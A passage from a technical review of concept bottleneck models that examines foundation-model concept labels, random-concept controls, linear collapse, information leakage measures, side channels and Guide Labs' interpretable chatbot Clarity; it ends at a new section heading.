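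Schmalwasser and colleagues express this as a condition on the label errors. The errors do no harm when the average of (c̃(x) − c*(x))·fⱼ(x) is zero for every feature j of the network, where c̃(x) is the label an image received, c*(x) is the true label and fⱼ(x) is the feature's activation. Suppose fⱼ is 1 for photographs with water and 0 for the others. The random labeller misses two boats on water and reports two on empty lakes, so its errors add up to −2 + 2 = 0. The consistent labeller's errors add up to +8, which pushes the model to treat water as a sign of a boat. For a feature that responds to boats themselves, the random errors add up to −4, so the condition does not hold exactly. But these errors only pull the scores towards the middle, and photographs with boats still score higher than those without.

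They derive two measures from this, the average size of the label errors and the strength of their correlation with the network's activations. Labels are dangerous when both are high. On Elements, the projections trained on different labels gave these results:

| Labels | Agreement with those labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, fitted predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
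| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The first row confirms that a model can recover almost completely from random errors. The errors of all three labelling models correlated with the activations, both here and on CUB, but random flips did not.

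Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text descriptions, has the best concept accuracy of the three models, but its correct-rule accuracy is barely above the roughly 0.03 expected from guessing. The detector often missed concepts that were present. But each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any image, and a score that stays low is usually right, as with the rare yellow bellies.

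The correlation measure did not show this. Its average was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion. The differences are tiny, and the correct rule ranks the three in nearly the opposite order. The measure can show that errors are systematic, but it seems a poor way to choose between labellers. It also requires the true concepts, so a developer would first have to label a sample by hand.

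### How good the labels from foundation models are

Elements is hard for models trained on natural photographs. Debole and colleagues compared the labels of several such models with existing annotations on three datasets, using the same list of concepts for each model. The table gives precision, the share of the model's labels that match the annotations, and then recall, the share of the annotations that the model reproduces.

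| Labelling model | Shapes3d (rendered objects) | CelebA (celebrity faces) | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The figures for birds are less reassuring than they look, because the prompt for LLaVA, a small model that answers questions about images, began by naming the class in the image. CUB's concept labels are the same for every bird of a species, so LLaVA could have answered from what it had learned about the species, without detecting the belly in the image.

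Models trained on poor concept labels still classified well. On Shapes3d, a model that learned its concepts from CLIP reached an F1 score of 0.96 on the final label, close to the 0.99 of a model trained on the true concepts. However, its average ROC-AUC for the concepts was 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the other model. The 0.31 is odd because random scores would get about 0.5, so these figures are safer for comparing models than for judging any one of them.

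More capable models should label better. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, compared GPT-4.1's labels with human labels for 293 bird attributes. Its labels matched 65.9% of the human ones when it was given only the concept's name, 69.5% when it was also given example images, and 74.0% when it labeled one image at a time instead of 25. This looks worse than LLaVA's result, but the comparison is unfair because De Santis and colleagues did not give GPT-4.1 the species. The human labels are also unreliable, so a mismatch is not always the model's mistake. A single non-expert judged each attribute and had to choose between options like "red belly" and "rufous belly".

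### Scores compared with their own labels

De Santis and colleagues also compared how well two kinds of concept bottleneck predict their concepts. In one, a language model proposes the concepts and Grounding DINO labels the images. In the other, the concepts come from a trained network's own features, and GPT-4.1 names and labels them. On CUB, the average ROC-AUC was 62.03% for the proposed concepts and 90.04% for those taken from the network. For the tenth of concepts predicted worst, the average was 45.60% for the proposed concepts, which is no better than guessing, and 79.05% for those taken from the network.

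There are no true labels for concepts that a model has just invented, so each method had to be tested on labels from its own labeller. If GPT-4.1 always wrote "boat" for an empty lake, a score that did the same would count as correct. The results therefore don't establish that the network's own concepts are much better grounded. De Santis and colleagues say that a high result shows only that the concepts are consistent and learnable, not that the model learned them as intended.

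The selection of images probably also helped. For the network's concepts, GPT-4.1 labelled mostly images in which the feature was either strongly active or inactive, which are easier to tell apart than randomly chosen images. Grounding DINO labelled every image for every concept.

When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model, the average on CUB fell from 90.04% to 74.49%. The concepts still came from the same network, but InternVL3.5 gave them more generic names, and the list shrank from 278 concepts to 195. More than half of the 28-point advantage therefore depended on which model did the naming and labelling.

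## What happens when the concept names are replaced with random words

If a concept bottleneck model classifies well because of its concepts, it should do worse with nonsense concepts. To test this, a developer replaces the concept names with meaningless ones, rebuilds the model in the same way and compares the two accuracies. Rebuilding is necessary because relabelling the scores of a finished model would leave its computation, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged.

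The test is easy to run on models that compute concept scores from text, because a vision-language model such as CLIP can score an image against any string of letters. Tapli and colleagues ran it with their list of random strings (such as "ukwnyhilecetox") and their list of Roman law terms (such as "mancipatio"). Their model had a linear concept encoder, which computes the concept scores, and a linear label predictor. It classified more than 85% of ImageNet100 images correctly with either list. A linear classifier trained directly on the image features, without concepts, got 91.3%, and random guessing would get 1%.

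*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) compared random dictionary phrases with equal numbers of concepts chosen by LaBo's method. The last three columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo's concepts | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 60 | 89.20 | 90.93 | 94.59 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 100 | 200 | 68.50 | 70.98 | 77.53 |
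| UCF101 (human actions) | 101 | 202 | 79.15 | 84.62 | 95.00 |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 400 | 52.23 | 65.13 | 71.68 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 200 | 400 | 68.78 | 69.86 | 75.25 |

Random phrases score within two percentage points of LaBo's concepts on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but 13 points lower on the bird dataset. Bird species often differ only in small details, which a phrase about something else is probably less likely to pick out by chance.

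### Two linear layers make one

Many models that get their concepts from a language model use only linear steps. A frozen network turns the image x into a list of d numbers, f(x). A matrix W_c turns these into K concept scores, and a second matrix, W_f, turns the concept scores into a score for each class. But two matrices in a row multiply into one:

W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x), where W = W_f W_c

The model is therefore an ordinary linear classifier on the image features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem.

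A small example shows why the names drop out. Suppose f(x) consists of two numbers, a and b, and the best score for some class is 3a − b. One nonsense concept happens to have the score a + b, and another a − b. The label predictor can give them the weights 1 and 2:

1·(a + b) + 2·(a − b) = 3a − b

Two other nonsense concepts, with scores 2a and a + b, can replace them. With weights 2 and −1, the class score is 2·2a − (a + b), which is again 3a − b. The two explanations list different concepts with different weights, but the class score is the same for every image.

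Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that the model's behaviour is independent of the concept set is too strong as a general statement. It assumes that the scores preserve all the information needed for classification and that the label predictor's weights can be any values.

The number of concepts limits what the scores preserve. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can distinguish, and W cannot have a higher rank than K. With only the concept a + b, no weight produces 3a − b. To reproduce every possible linear classifier, W_c needs rank d, and therefore at least d concepts. Tapli and colleagues had more than that, with 2,500 random strings for a network that produces 2,048 features. A single classifier for 100 classes needs at most 100 directions, but a short list of random strings may miss the ones it needs.

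Recovering a good classifier from random concepts usually requires giving a small weight to almost every concept score, so a sparsity penalty, which discourages non-zero weights, makes it harder. But a mild penalty is not enough to prevent it, since Tapli and colleagues trained their label predictors with one and still got these results.

### Why a modest number of random concepts can be enough

Wang and Paschke reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 64 random phrases, although their version of CLIP produces 512 features. The rank argument alone would suggest that about as many random concepts as features are needed. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that *VLG-CBM* (2024) proved a result of this kind: the expected error of random projections reaches zero as the number of concepts (K) approaches the number of features (d).

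Schmalwasser and colleagues offer an explanation. A network's activations probably lie on or near a surface whose dimension, m, is far smaller than the dimension of the full activation space, d. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that projecting a finite set of points onto enough random directions approximately preserves the distances between them. A version for smooth surfaces extends this to every point on the surface, and the number of directions it requires grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d. If the distances are preserved, so is most of the information in the activations, and a flexible enough label predictor can use it.

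They also construct such a predictor explicitly for a simpler case, under three assumptions:

- The activations a lie on a flat m-dimensional subspace, so that a = Uz, where z contains only m numbers and U is a fixed matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1.
- The network's original classifier is linear before the final softmax, so its prediction is softmax(W_g a).
- The concept scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a K × d matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution, K is at least m, and σ is a function that can be inverted.

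The label predictor then recovers the original prediction in four steps:

1. Undo σ, which gives σ⁻¹(c) = Pa = PUz.
2. Recover z. The matrix PU has K rows and m columns, and because P is random, these columns are independent with probability 1. The pseudoinverse (PU)†, which inverts such a matrix even if it is not square, gives z = (PU)†σ⁻¹(c).
3. Multiply by U to get the original activations, a = U(PU)†σ⁻¹(c).
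4. Apply the original classifier, softmax(W_g a).

The model with meaningless concepts now makes exactly the same predictions as the network without a bottleneck. If a network had 512 features but its activations lay in a 60-dimensional subspace, 60 random concepts would be enough to match its predictions exactly.

Real activations are at best close to such a subspace, and when K barely exceeds m, small deviations from it can cause large reconstruction errors. The construction shows that a suitable predictor exists, but training may not find it. If σ is nonlinear, a linear label predictor can't undo σ.

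Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore also tested the idea by drawing random directions, freezing them and training only a linear label predictor on the resulting scores, with σ left out. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and Elements, accuracy approached that of the model without a bottleneck as the number of directions grew. A separate linear decoder also reconstructed the original activations with decreasing error, as expected. Models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions.

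### How to read the comparison

If a model is as accurate with random words as with the real concept names, its accuracy is no evidence that the names matter. The real concept scores may still be correct. On Elements, for example, the scores that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on the task's own images were perfectly accurate, even though a classifier using random directions is also accurate.

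Even if the real names do much better than random words, the concept scores may not be grounded in the features they name. For example, a "yellow belly" score that responds to yellow anywhere on the bird could still do better than one for a random phrase.

Correcting a score and watching the prediction is a more direct test of whether a label predictor uses the score as its name implies. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports such a test on CIFAR-10, using CLIP's labels in place of the true concepts. After 50 randomly chosen corrections, the accuracy of a label-free concept bottleneck, which has two linear layers like the model above, fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. A model that passes only yes-or-no concepts to its label predictor improved from 86.8% to 89.3%. The fall suggests that the label-free model was using its scores for something other than what their names describe, though the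 corrections may also have been on a different scale from the continuous scores it was trained on.

### Concepts annotated only on images of their own class

Random words can also succeed because of how a model gets its training labels. *VLG-CBM* (2024) introduced a model of the same name, which takes concepts from a language model and labels images with the object detector Grounding DINO. De Santis and colleagues point out that the original version assigns each concept to certain classes beforehand, looks for it only in images of those classes, and counts it as absent in all other images.

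Suppose the concept "bird pizza" belongs to the cardinal. The detector checks for it only in cardinal photographs and reports it in 40% of them, more or less at random. A network trained on these labels will learn to give cardinals a score of about 0.4 and every other bird 0. It has learned to recognise cardinals, and the label predictor can identify the species from this score alone.

A sensible name would not solve the problem. If "red crest" belongs only to the cardinal, the training labels mark every other species as lacking one, and the network learns to give other birds with red crests a low score for that concept.

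De Santis and colleagues tested this on CUB by replacing every concept with the word "bird" followed by a random dictionary word, as in their example "bird pizza". They included "bird" so that the labelling models would detect the concept in at least some images. They kept the number of concepts and their assignment to classes unchanged. With real or random names, the model nearly matched the ordinary network's 76.67% accuracy while relying on only one or two concepts per prediction. Neither a short concept list nor a strict sparsity penalty can expose this failure, because the model needs only one concept per class.

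When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random names. They estimate that this extra labelling would take about 300 days of GPU time on the full ImageNet.

### Non-linear encoders and trees

Tapli and colleagues propose to prevent the linear collapse with a non-linear concept encoder. Their encoder has two linear layers separated by a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. Its accuracy on ImageNet100 was about 85% with relevant concepts and roughly 25 percentage points lower with random strings. That is still about 60%, or some 60 times better than guessing.

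Part of the collapse remains, because the encoder ends in a linear layer and the label predictor is linear too. If W₁ and W₂ are the two layers of the encoder, the class scores are

W_f W₂ ReLU(W₁ f(x))

and W_f W₂ again multiplies into a single matrix. The label predictor can therefore still treat the concept scores as a re-coding of the hidden layer before them. The concept list can matter through what the hidden layer learns while the encoder is training to reproduce the scores, and this may be why random strings do worse. But it falls short of the claim by Tapli and colleagues that the ReLU forces predictions to "genuinely pass through the concept space".

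The non-linear encoder also lowers accuracy. In Tapli and colleagues' ablation, the linear model scored 87.96% and the non-linear one 82.27%. Training the label predictor to imitate a classifier without a bottleneck raised the non-linear model's score to 85.56%. The researchers acknowledge that models trained this way still need testing for leakage.

Wang and Paschke change the model's structure instead. They noticed that an ordinary bottleneck used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to recognise a cat. Their model sorts images through a tree, for example separating animals from vehicles before cats from dogs. Each branching point has its own small set of concepts, so vehicle concepts have little influence on the choice between cats and dogs. In theory, a tree with m branching points needs about m times as many random concepts as a flat model, because each point needs enough of its own.

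On CIFAR-10, the tree scored 91.59% with real concepts and 76.46% with random phrases. A flat model with random phrases scored 89.20%. The benefit of real concepts was smaller on TinyImageNet, which has more classes. The tree scored 70.79% there with real concepts and 64.89% with random phrases.

Wang and Paschke summarise such results as the relative gain from real concepts:

gain = (accuracy with real concepts − accuracy with random concepts) / accuracy with random concepts

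On CIFAR-10, the gain from using real concepts instead of random phrases is 19.8% for the tree and 1.9% for LaBo, but some of the gain comes from how the real concepts were selected, not from what they mean. With randomly selected real concepts, the tree scored 81.25%. That is closer to its result with random phrases than to the 92.26% it reached in the same experiment with concepts selected to separate the classes. A fairer control would apply the same selection procedure to a large pool of random phrases.

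The tree also used about 7 concepts per class, compared with 57 for the flat models, which had no sparsity penalty in this comparison. So it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a tree and how much any model would gain from using fewer concepts.

### Counting the concepts behind a prediction

*VLG-CBM* introduced a measure for this, the number of effective concepts, or NEC. It is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class:

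NEC = (1/C)·Σᵣ (number of concepts k with wₖᵣ ≠ 0)

where C is the number of classes and wₖᵣ is the weight of concept k for class r. Developers can train label predictors with different sparsity penalties and compare models at the same NEC. A model then can't win simply by spreading its decision over hundreds of scores.

De Santis and colleagues object that NEC also restricts the vocabulary of the whole model. Their dataset of skin lesions has seven classes, so an NEC of 5 allows at most 35 concepts in total. But one class may include images that look very different from one another and call for different concepts, even if each image needs only a few. They therefore propose the number of contributing concepts, or NCC, which counts concepts separately for each image:

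1. For image i and class r, compute the absolute contribution of every concept, |sₖ·wₖᵣ|, where sₖ is the concept's score for that image.
2. Sort the contributions from largest to smallest.
3. Count how many are needed, starting from the largest, to reach a share τ of their total. De Santis and colleagues use τ = 0.95.
4. Average this count over all images and classes.

For example, if the absolute contributions are 6, 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, they add up to 10, and the target is 9.5. The three largest add up to only 9 and the four largest to 9.6, so the count is four. NEC would count all five. With τ = 1, the two measures agree unless a score is exactly zero.

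On the skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues' model used 47 different concepts and reached 72.75% accuracy at an NCC of 5, compared with 29 concepts and 69.38% at an NEC of 5. The drawback of this flexibility is that NCC ignores the smallest contributions. If two classes are nearly tied, the concepts in the remaining 5% can decide between them, and a reader who sees only the main contributions would not know why the model chose one class over the other.

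### Real and random bird concepts at equal sparsity

De Santis and colleagues used NCC to compare real and random names in their own model, the mechanistic concept bottleneck. It takes its concepts from a trained network in four stages:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations and discard features that hardly ever activate.
2. They show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. GPT-4.1 proposes a short name, which must not be the name of a class, and a later step merges near-identical names.
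3. GPT-4.1 judges whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images, half of which activate the feature. It sees the name together with 25 reference images. The selection spreads the images across classes, so that a concept does not become tied to one of them.
4. They train a new concept layer on these judgements, then a sparse linear label predictor on its scores.

De Santis and colleagues include the third stage because the name may not fit the feature. Using the autoencoder's features directly as concept scores would be cheaper. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the bird model's 278 concepts.

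At an NCC of 5, this model classified 73.70% of the bird photographs correctly, 3 percentage points less than the ordinary network. VLG-CBM, with every concept annotated across all images, got 69.12%, and the label-free concept bottleneck got 58.08%.

De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names with random words before the third stage and removed the reference images, which would have revealed the original concepts. The results depended on sparsity. At an NCC of 3 to 5, the mechanistic model did better with its real concepts than with random words, but from an NCC of about 10, random words did about as well. For VLG-CBM with annotation across all images, real concepts were only slightly better than random words even at low NCC.

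Models given random words still performed far above chance, even when they used few concepts. One reason may be that sparsity limits how many concepts the label predictor uses for a class, but not which ones. There are about 13 billion ways to choose 5 concepts out of 278, and training can search for a combination that happens to separate the class from the others. Each concept score is also a continuous number, which can carry much more information than a yes or no. De Santis and colleagues accept that controlling NCC does not eliminate leakage.

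These curves also affect how to read published comparisons. De Santis and colleagues report accuracy at an NCC of 5 and average accuracy over NCC levels of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. On the birds, the mechanistic model leads the label-free model by 15.6 points at an NCC of 5, but by only 3.1 points in the average. Five of those six levels are in the range where the mechanistic model did about as well with random words as with its real concepts.

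## Information that passes through or around the named concepts unseen

Suppose a model distinguishes two equally common bird species, A and B, and every photograph shows the bird's beak. The score for "beak" is 0.9 for species A and 0.7 for species B. Rounded to 0 or 1, the score is 1 for every photograph, which is correct but contains no information about the species. The unrounded score contains one bit of information, enough to identify the species, and the label predictor only needs to compare it with 0.8. A reader who sees "beak: 0.7" will probably think the beak was slightly hard to see.

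Concept accuracy cannot detect this leakage, because the score is perfectly accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. Here Cᵢ is the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ is its score and Y is the label.

- Task leakage: the score contains more information about the label than the concept does, so I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y). For the beak, 1 > 0.
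- Inter-concept leakage: the score contains more information about a different concept j than concept i does, so I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ). A "yellow belly" score that also responds to the breast is an example.

The second definition needs two different concepts. No score can contain more information about a concept than the concept itself, so with i = j the inequality would never hold.

### How to measure leakage

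Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn these definitions into two scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what the model's score and the true concept reveal about the label, as a share of the label's total uncertainty H(y):

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ;y)/H(y))

For the beak, this is 1/1 − 0/1 = 1, the maximum. A negative difference means the model learned the concept poorly, so the formula replaces the difference with zero. The model's CTL is the average over all concepts.

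The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the two true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Parisini and colleagues compute these quantities with the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which calculates mutual information from the distances between each data point and its nearest neighbours. They use an estimator because the scores are continuous, so counting cases would not work.

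Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead ask what all the scores together reveal about the label to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c)

They estimate it in four steps:

1. Train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores.
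2. Calibrate both, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.
3. On new data, average −log₂ p for each classifier, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

In the beak example, the first classifier can only give each species a probability of 50%, so its loss is 1 bit. The second is always right, so its loss is 0 bits. The leakage is the difference, 1 bit.

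The two approaches can disagree. Suppose a model has two scores that are each 0.9 or 0.7 at random, but are always equal for species A and always different for species B. Neither score alone gives any information about the species or the other score, so CTL and ICL detect nothing. Together the scores determine the species, and the measure of Makonnen and colleagues detects the full bit. But their measure does not count the breast colour leaked by a "yellow belly" score if "yellow breast" is also on the list, because both classifiers already have that information.

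Makonnen and colleagues have mostly tested their measure on artificial data, where they could set the leakage to 30 levels. In nearly every set-up, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell. They did so most reliably when the classifiers were XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. A few estimates were negative, although the true amount of information can't be. The measure will also underestimate the leakage if the classifier is too weak to find the pattern in the scores.

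### Corrections as a test

A tester can also detect leakage without these estimators, by correcting the scores and checking how the predictions change. In the beak example, every score becomes 1, the label predictor chooses species A every time, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Accuracy falls even though the corrected scores are true, because the correction erased the information the model was using.

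Parisini and colleagues trained two models on 3dshapes, a set of rendered objects, varying only how strongly training penalized concept errors. Both models had perfect concept and task accuracy. When given all the true concepts, however, one still classified everything correctly while the other was right only about a third of the time, which shows how much ordinary metrics can miss.

An intervention score summarises the test. It is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given those concepts. Across eight datasets, this score's correlation with CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and its correlation with ICL from 0.41 to 0.86. CTL did better on every dataset than the Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure of how well each concept score predicts the other concepts. ICL did worse than the older measure on three of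 the eight, so the claim that both new scores outperform it throughout is too strong.

The intervention score is also an imperfect benchmark. It is zero for the beak model, because no label predictor can exceed 50% when the only concept is always present. Parisini and colleagues accept that good results after correction do not rule out leakage, but they treat bad results as certain evidence of it, which seems slightly too confident. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that when scores are unbounded, a fully certain "yes" corresponds to an infinite score. Testers usually substitute the 95th percentile of the observed scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". If the label predictor rarely saw such values in training, that alone could lower its accuracy.

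Concept embedding models show why the opposite result is not reassuring either. These models compute two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and mix them according to the concept's probability p:

v = p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed lists. A correction sets p to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two lists in each mix, but both lists come from the image and can contain any information about it. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier finding that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left the task accuracy of such models essentially unchanged.

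Training often includes random corrections, and the model can learn to respond well to them for the wrong reason. It can put more information about the label into whichever list matches the truth, so a correction improves the prediction by selecting the more informative list, regardless of what the concept means. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it on two of the five datasets they examined.

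### What makes models leak

In their experiments, Parisini and colleagues identify four causes:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Leakage fell as they raised λ, the weight of concept errors in training, but never to zero. At λ above about 10, the models began to learn the label poorly or leak more.
- **Scores with room to spare.** A yes-or-no concept needs one bit. Models with unbounded scores leaked more than models with probabilities, even under strong supervision.
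- **An incomplete list of concepts.** After they removed some of the concepts, leakage was higher in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and λ.
- **A label predictor that is too simple.** When the label depended on the concepts in a non-linear way, a linear label predictor increased leakage in 7 of 9 combinations.

To illustrate an incomplete list, they describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the list omits. Training rewards the model for encoding any clue about spread in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade will then unknowingly change the model's information about spread as well.

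The last cause creates a dilemma for developers, who often choose a linear label predictor because people can read its weights. If the task is not linear, the scores those weights multiply become harder to interpret. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors, from linear to complex, on the true concepts before building the model. If only the complex ones do well, the linear one is too simple. If none does well, the list of concepts is probably incomplete.

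Passing only yes-or-no values to the label predictor prevents most leakage. When the model's two parts were also trained independently, the leakage measures CTL and ICL were close to zero. Makonnen and colleagues cite evidence that yes-or-no values can still leak a little, presumably because a pattern of wrong answers can carry information.

### Why the ordinary bottleneck does not restrict information

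Almudévar and colleagues argue that these failures follow from the training objective. It rewards a concept's internal representation, zⱼ, for containing everything about concept j (sufficiency), but does not require it to exclude everything else (minimality). Even a zⱼ that encoded the entire image could satisfy the objective perfectly.

Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information about the image that remains in zⱼ once the concept is known. For a yes-or-no concept, it works as follows:

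1. Fix a target for the representation, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.
2. Let the network compute a value for the image, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1.
3. Penalize half the squared distance between the network's value and the target, with a weight γ.

Both species in the beak example have the same target, so the penalty pulls their values together. If the values ended up at 3.1 and 2.9, the best possible guess of the species from one noisy value would be right only 54% of the time.

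Almudévar and colleagues tested the remedy by leaving some known attributes off the concept list. They measured how much of the uncertainty remaining after the listed concepts were known was removed by the representation. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with the minimal model at its highest γ.

| Dataset | Uncertainty removed, ordinary | Uncertainty removed, minimal | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, minimal |
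|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. The ordinary model was still right 99.9% of the time. A model that passed only yes-or-no concept predictions to its label predictor was right 24.2% of the time, so about three quarters of the ordinary model's accuracy must have come from information that its concept names do not cover. Ordinary models also kept information irrelevant to the task, such as the vertical position of the arm.

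The remedy worked almost perfectly on these artificial images but removed hardly any of the unlisted information on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult on more varied data. They also argue that the loss of accuracy "should not be viewed negatively", because it shows that the model relies less on hidden information. Developers who have to deploy the model may still object to the lower accuracy.

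### Side channels

A developer can also give the model an open side channel, such as some unnamed numbers that the label predictor receives beside the concept scores. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much such a model depends on the unnamed part:

1. Record the model's prediction for every test input.
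2. Disable the side channel by making its value independent of the input, for example by averaging the model's output over the side-channel values of the training data.
3. Record the predictions again.
4. Compute the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS), the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree.

If 600 of 1,000 predictions stay the same, SIS is 60%. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this case, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%.

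A high SIS can be misleading when one label is very common. Suppose a bank's model approves 90% of applicants, and approves everyone when its side channel is disabled. Its SIS is then 90%, although the named concepts may not have influenced any decision. Reporting the model's accuracy with the side channel disabled, alongside the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, would reveal this problem.

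In the experiments, models trained only for accuracy had low SIS, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits. The concepts in that task were the digits themselves, so the side channel was unnecessary. Training only for accuracy does not favor the named concepts over the side channel when both lead to the right answer.

A model with a linear label predictor can need the side channel even when its concepts are complete. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate "yes" from "no". The side channel can supply two extra numbers, "only the first is present" and "only the second is present", which the label predictor can add to get the label. On the digit task, the accurate models with linear label predictors depended almost entirely on the side channel, and those that didn't depend on it were inaccurate.

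Debot and Marra also add the disagreement between the two modes to the training loss as a penalty. In a linear model that judges whether a celebrity looks young, the penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. It also shifted many of the largest weights from unnamed side-channel numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

The penalty also made models respond better to corrected concepts, but a model that responds well can still have a low SIS. It can use its concepts heavily and still take a lot of information from the side channel. SIS also doesn't detect extra information carried in the concept scores themselves. The beak model would get an SIS of 100% because it has no side channel. A developer therefore needs SIS to measure the information that bypasses the concepts, and a leakage measure for the information that passes through them.

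### A language model with named concepts

The same questions apply to Clarity, a commercial chatbot that the company Guide Labs launched in June 2026. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) calls it "the first inherently interpretable AI platform". It is available by invitation as a research preview. A panel beside each answer lists the concepts behind each chunk of text, and users can amplify or suppress a concept.

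Clarity runs on Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. An ordinary language model computes a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a list of weights for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) to get that token's score. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of known concepts, which the model learned from labelled text, u is a weighted sum of concepts it discovered on its own, and ε is the remainder. The model has about 33,000 known concepts and 100,000 discovered ones, according to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*. Because the last step is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. If "lion" gets 2.0 from known concepts, 1.5 from discovered ones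 and 0.5 from the remainder, its score is 4.0, and half of it comes from concepts whose meaning someone defined in advance.

This is more than most chatbots offer, but the three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random, because the remainder ε is defined as h − k − u. Training pushes information into the concepts, partly by randomly dropping the remainder so that the model cannot rely on it. Guide Labs report that in larger models, more of the prediction passes through the concepts rather than the remainder. The share that passes through the known concepts alone matters more to a reader, since a discovered concept is only as useful as the name someone later finds for it. One could also compute SIS by replacing u and ε with their averages and counting how often the most likely token changes.

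The company's own report also describes a separate problem, leakage into the known concepts. If the variable for "sports" also contains hidden information about gender, the panel will correctly show how much that variable contributed, but the label "sports" will describe only part of what the variable contains.

In one part of the report's human study, eight annotators saw characteristic words for 34 concepts and rated how well various names fitted them. The names in Guide Labs' library averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 for the best-rated type of deliberately wrong name. This is good evidence that the names fit the words, but the study doesn't show whether the trained model's variables contain only what the names describe.

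In one of Plant and Guo's demonstrations, Clarity described a computer scientist in male terms, and the description became gender-neutral after they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns". They conclude that one can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. But the name "Person-Role Nouns" does not refer to gender. Either the concept also carries gender, which would be leakage, or suppressing it happened to remove the words that revealed gender. In both cases, a neutral description does not show that gender would have no influence on a hiring recommendation.

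### The case for leakage

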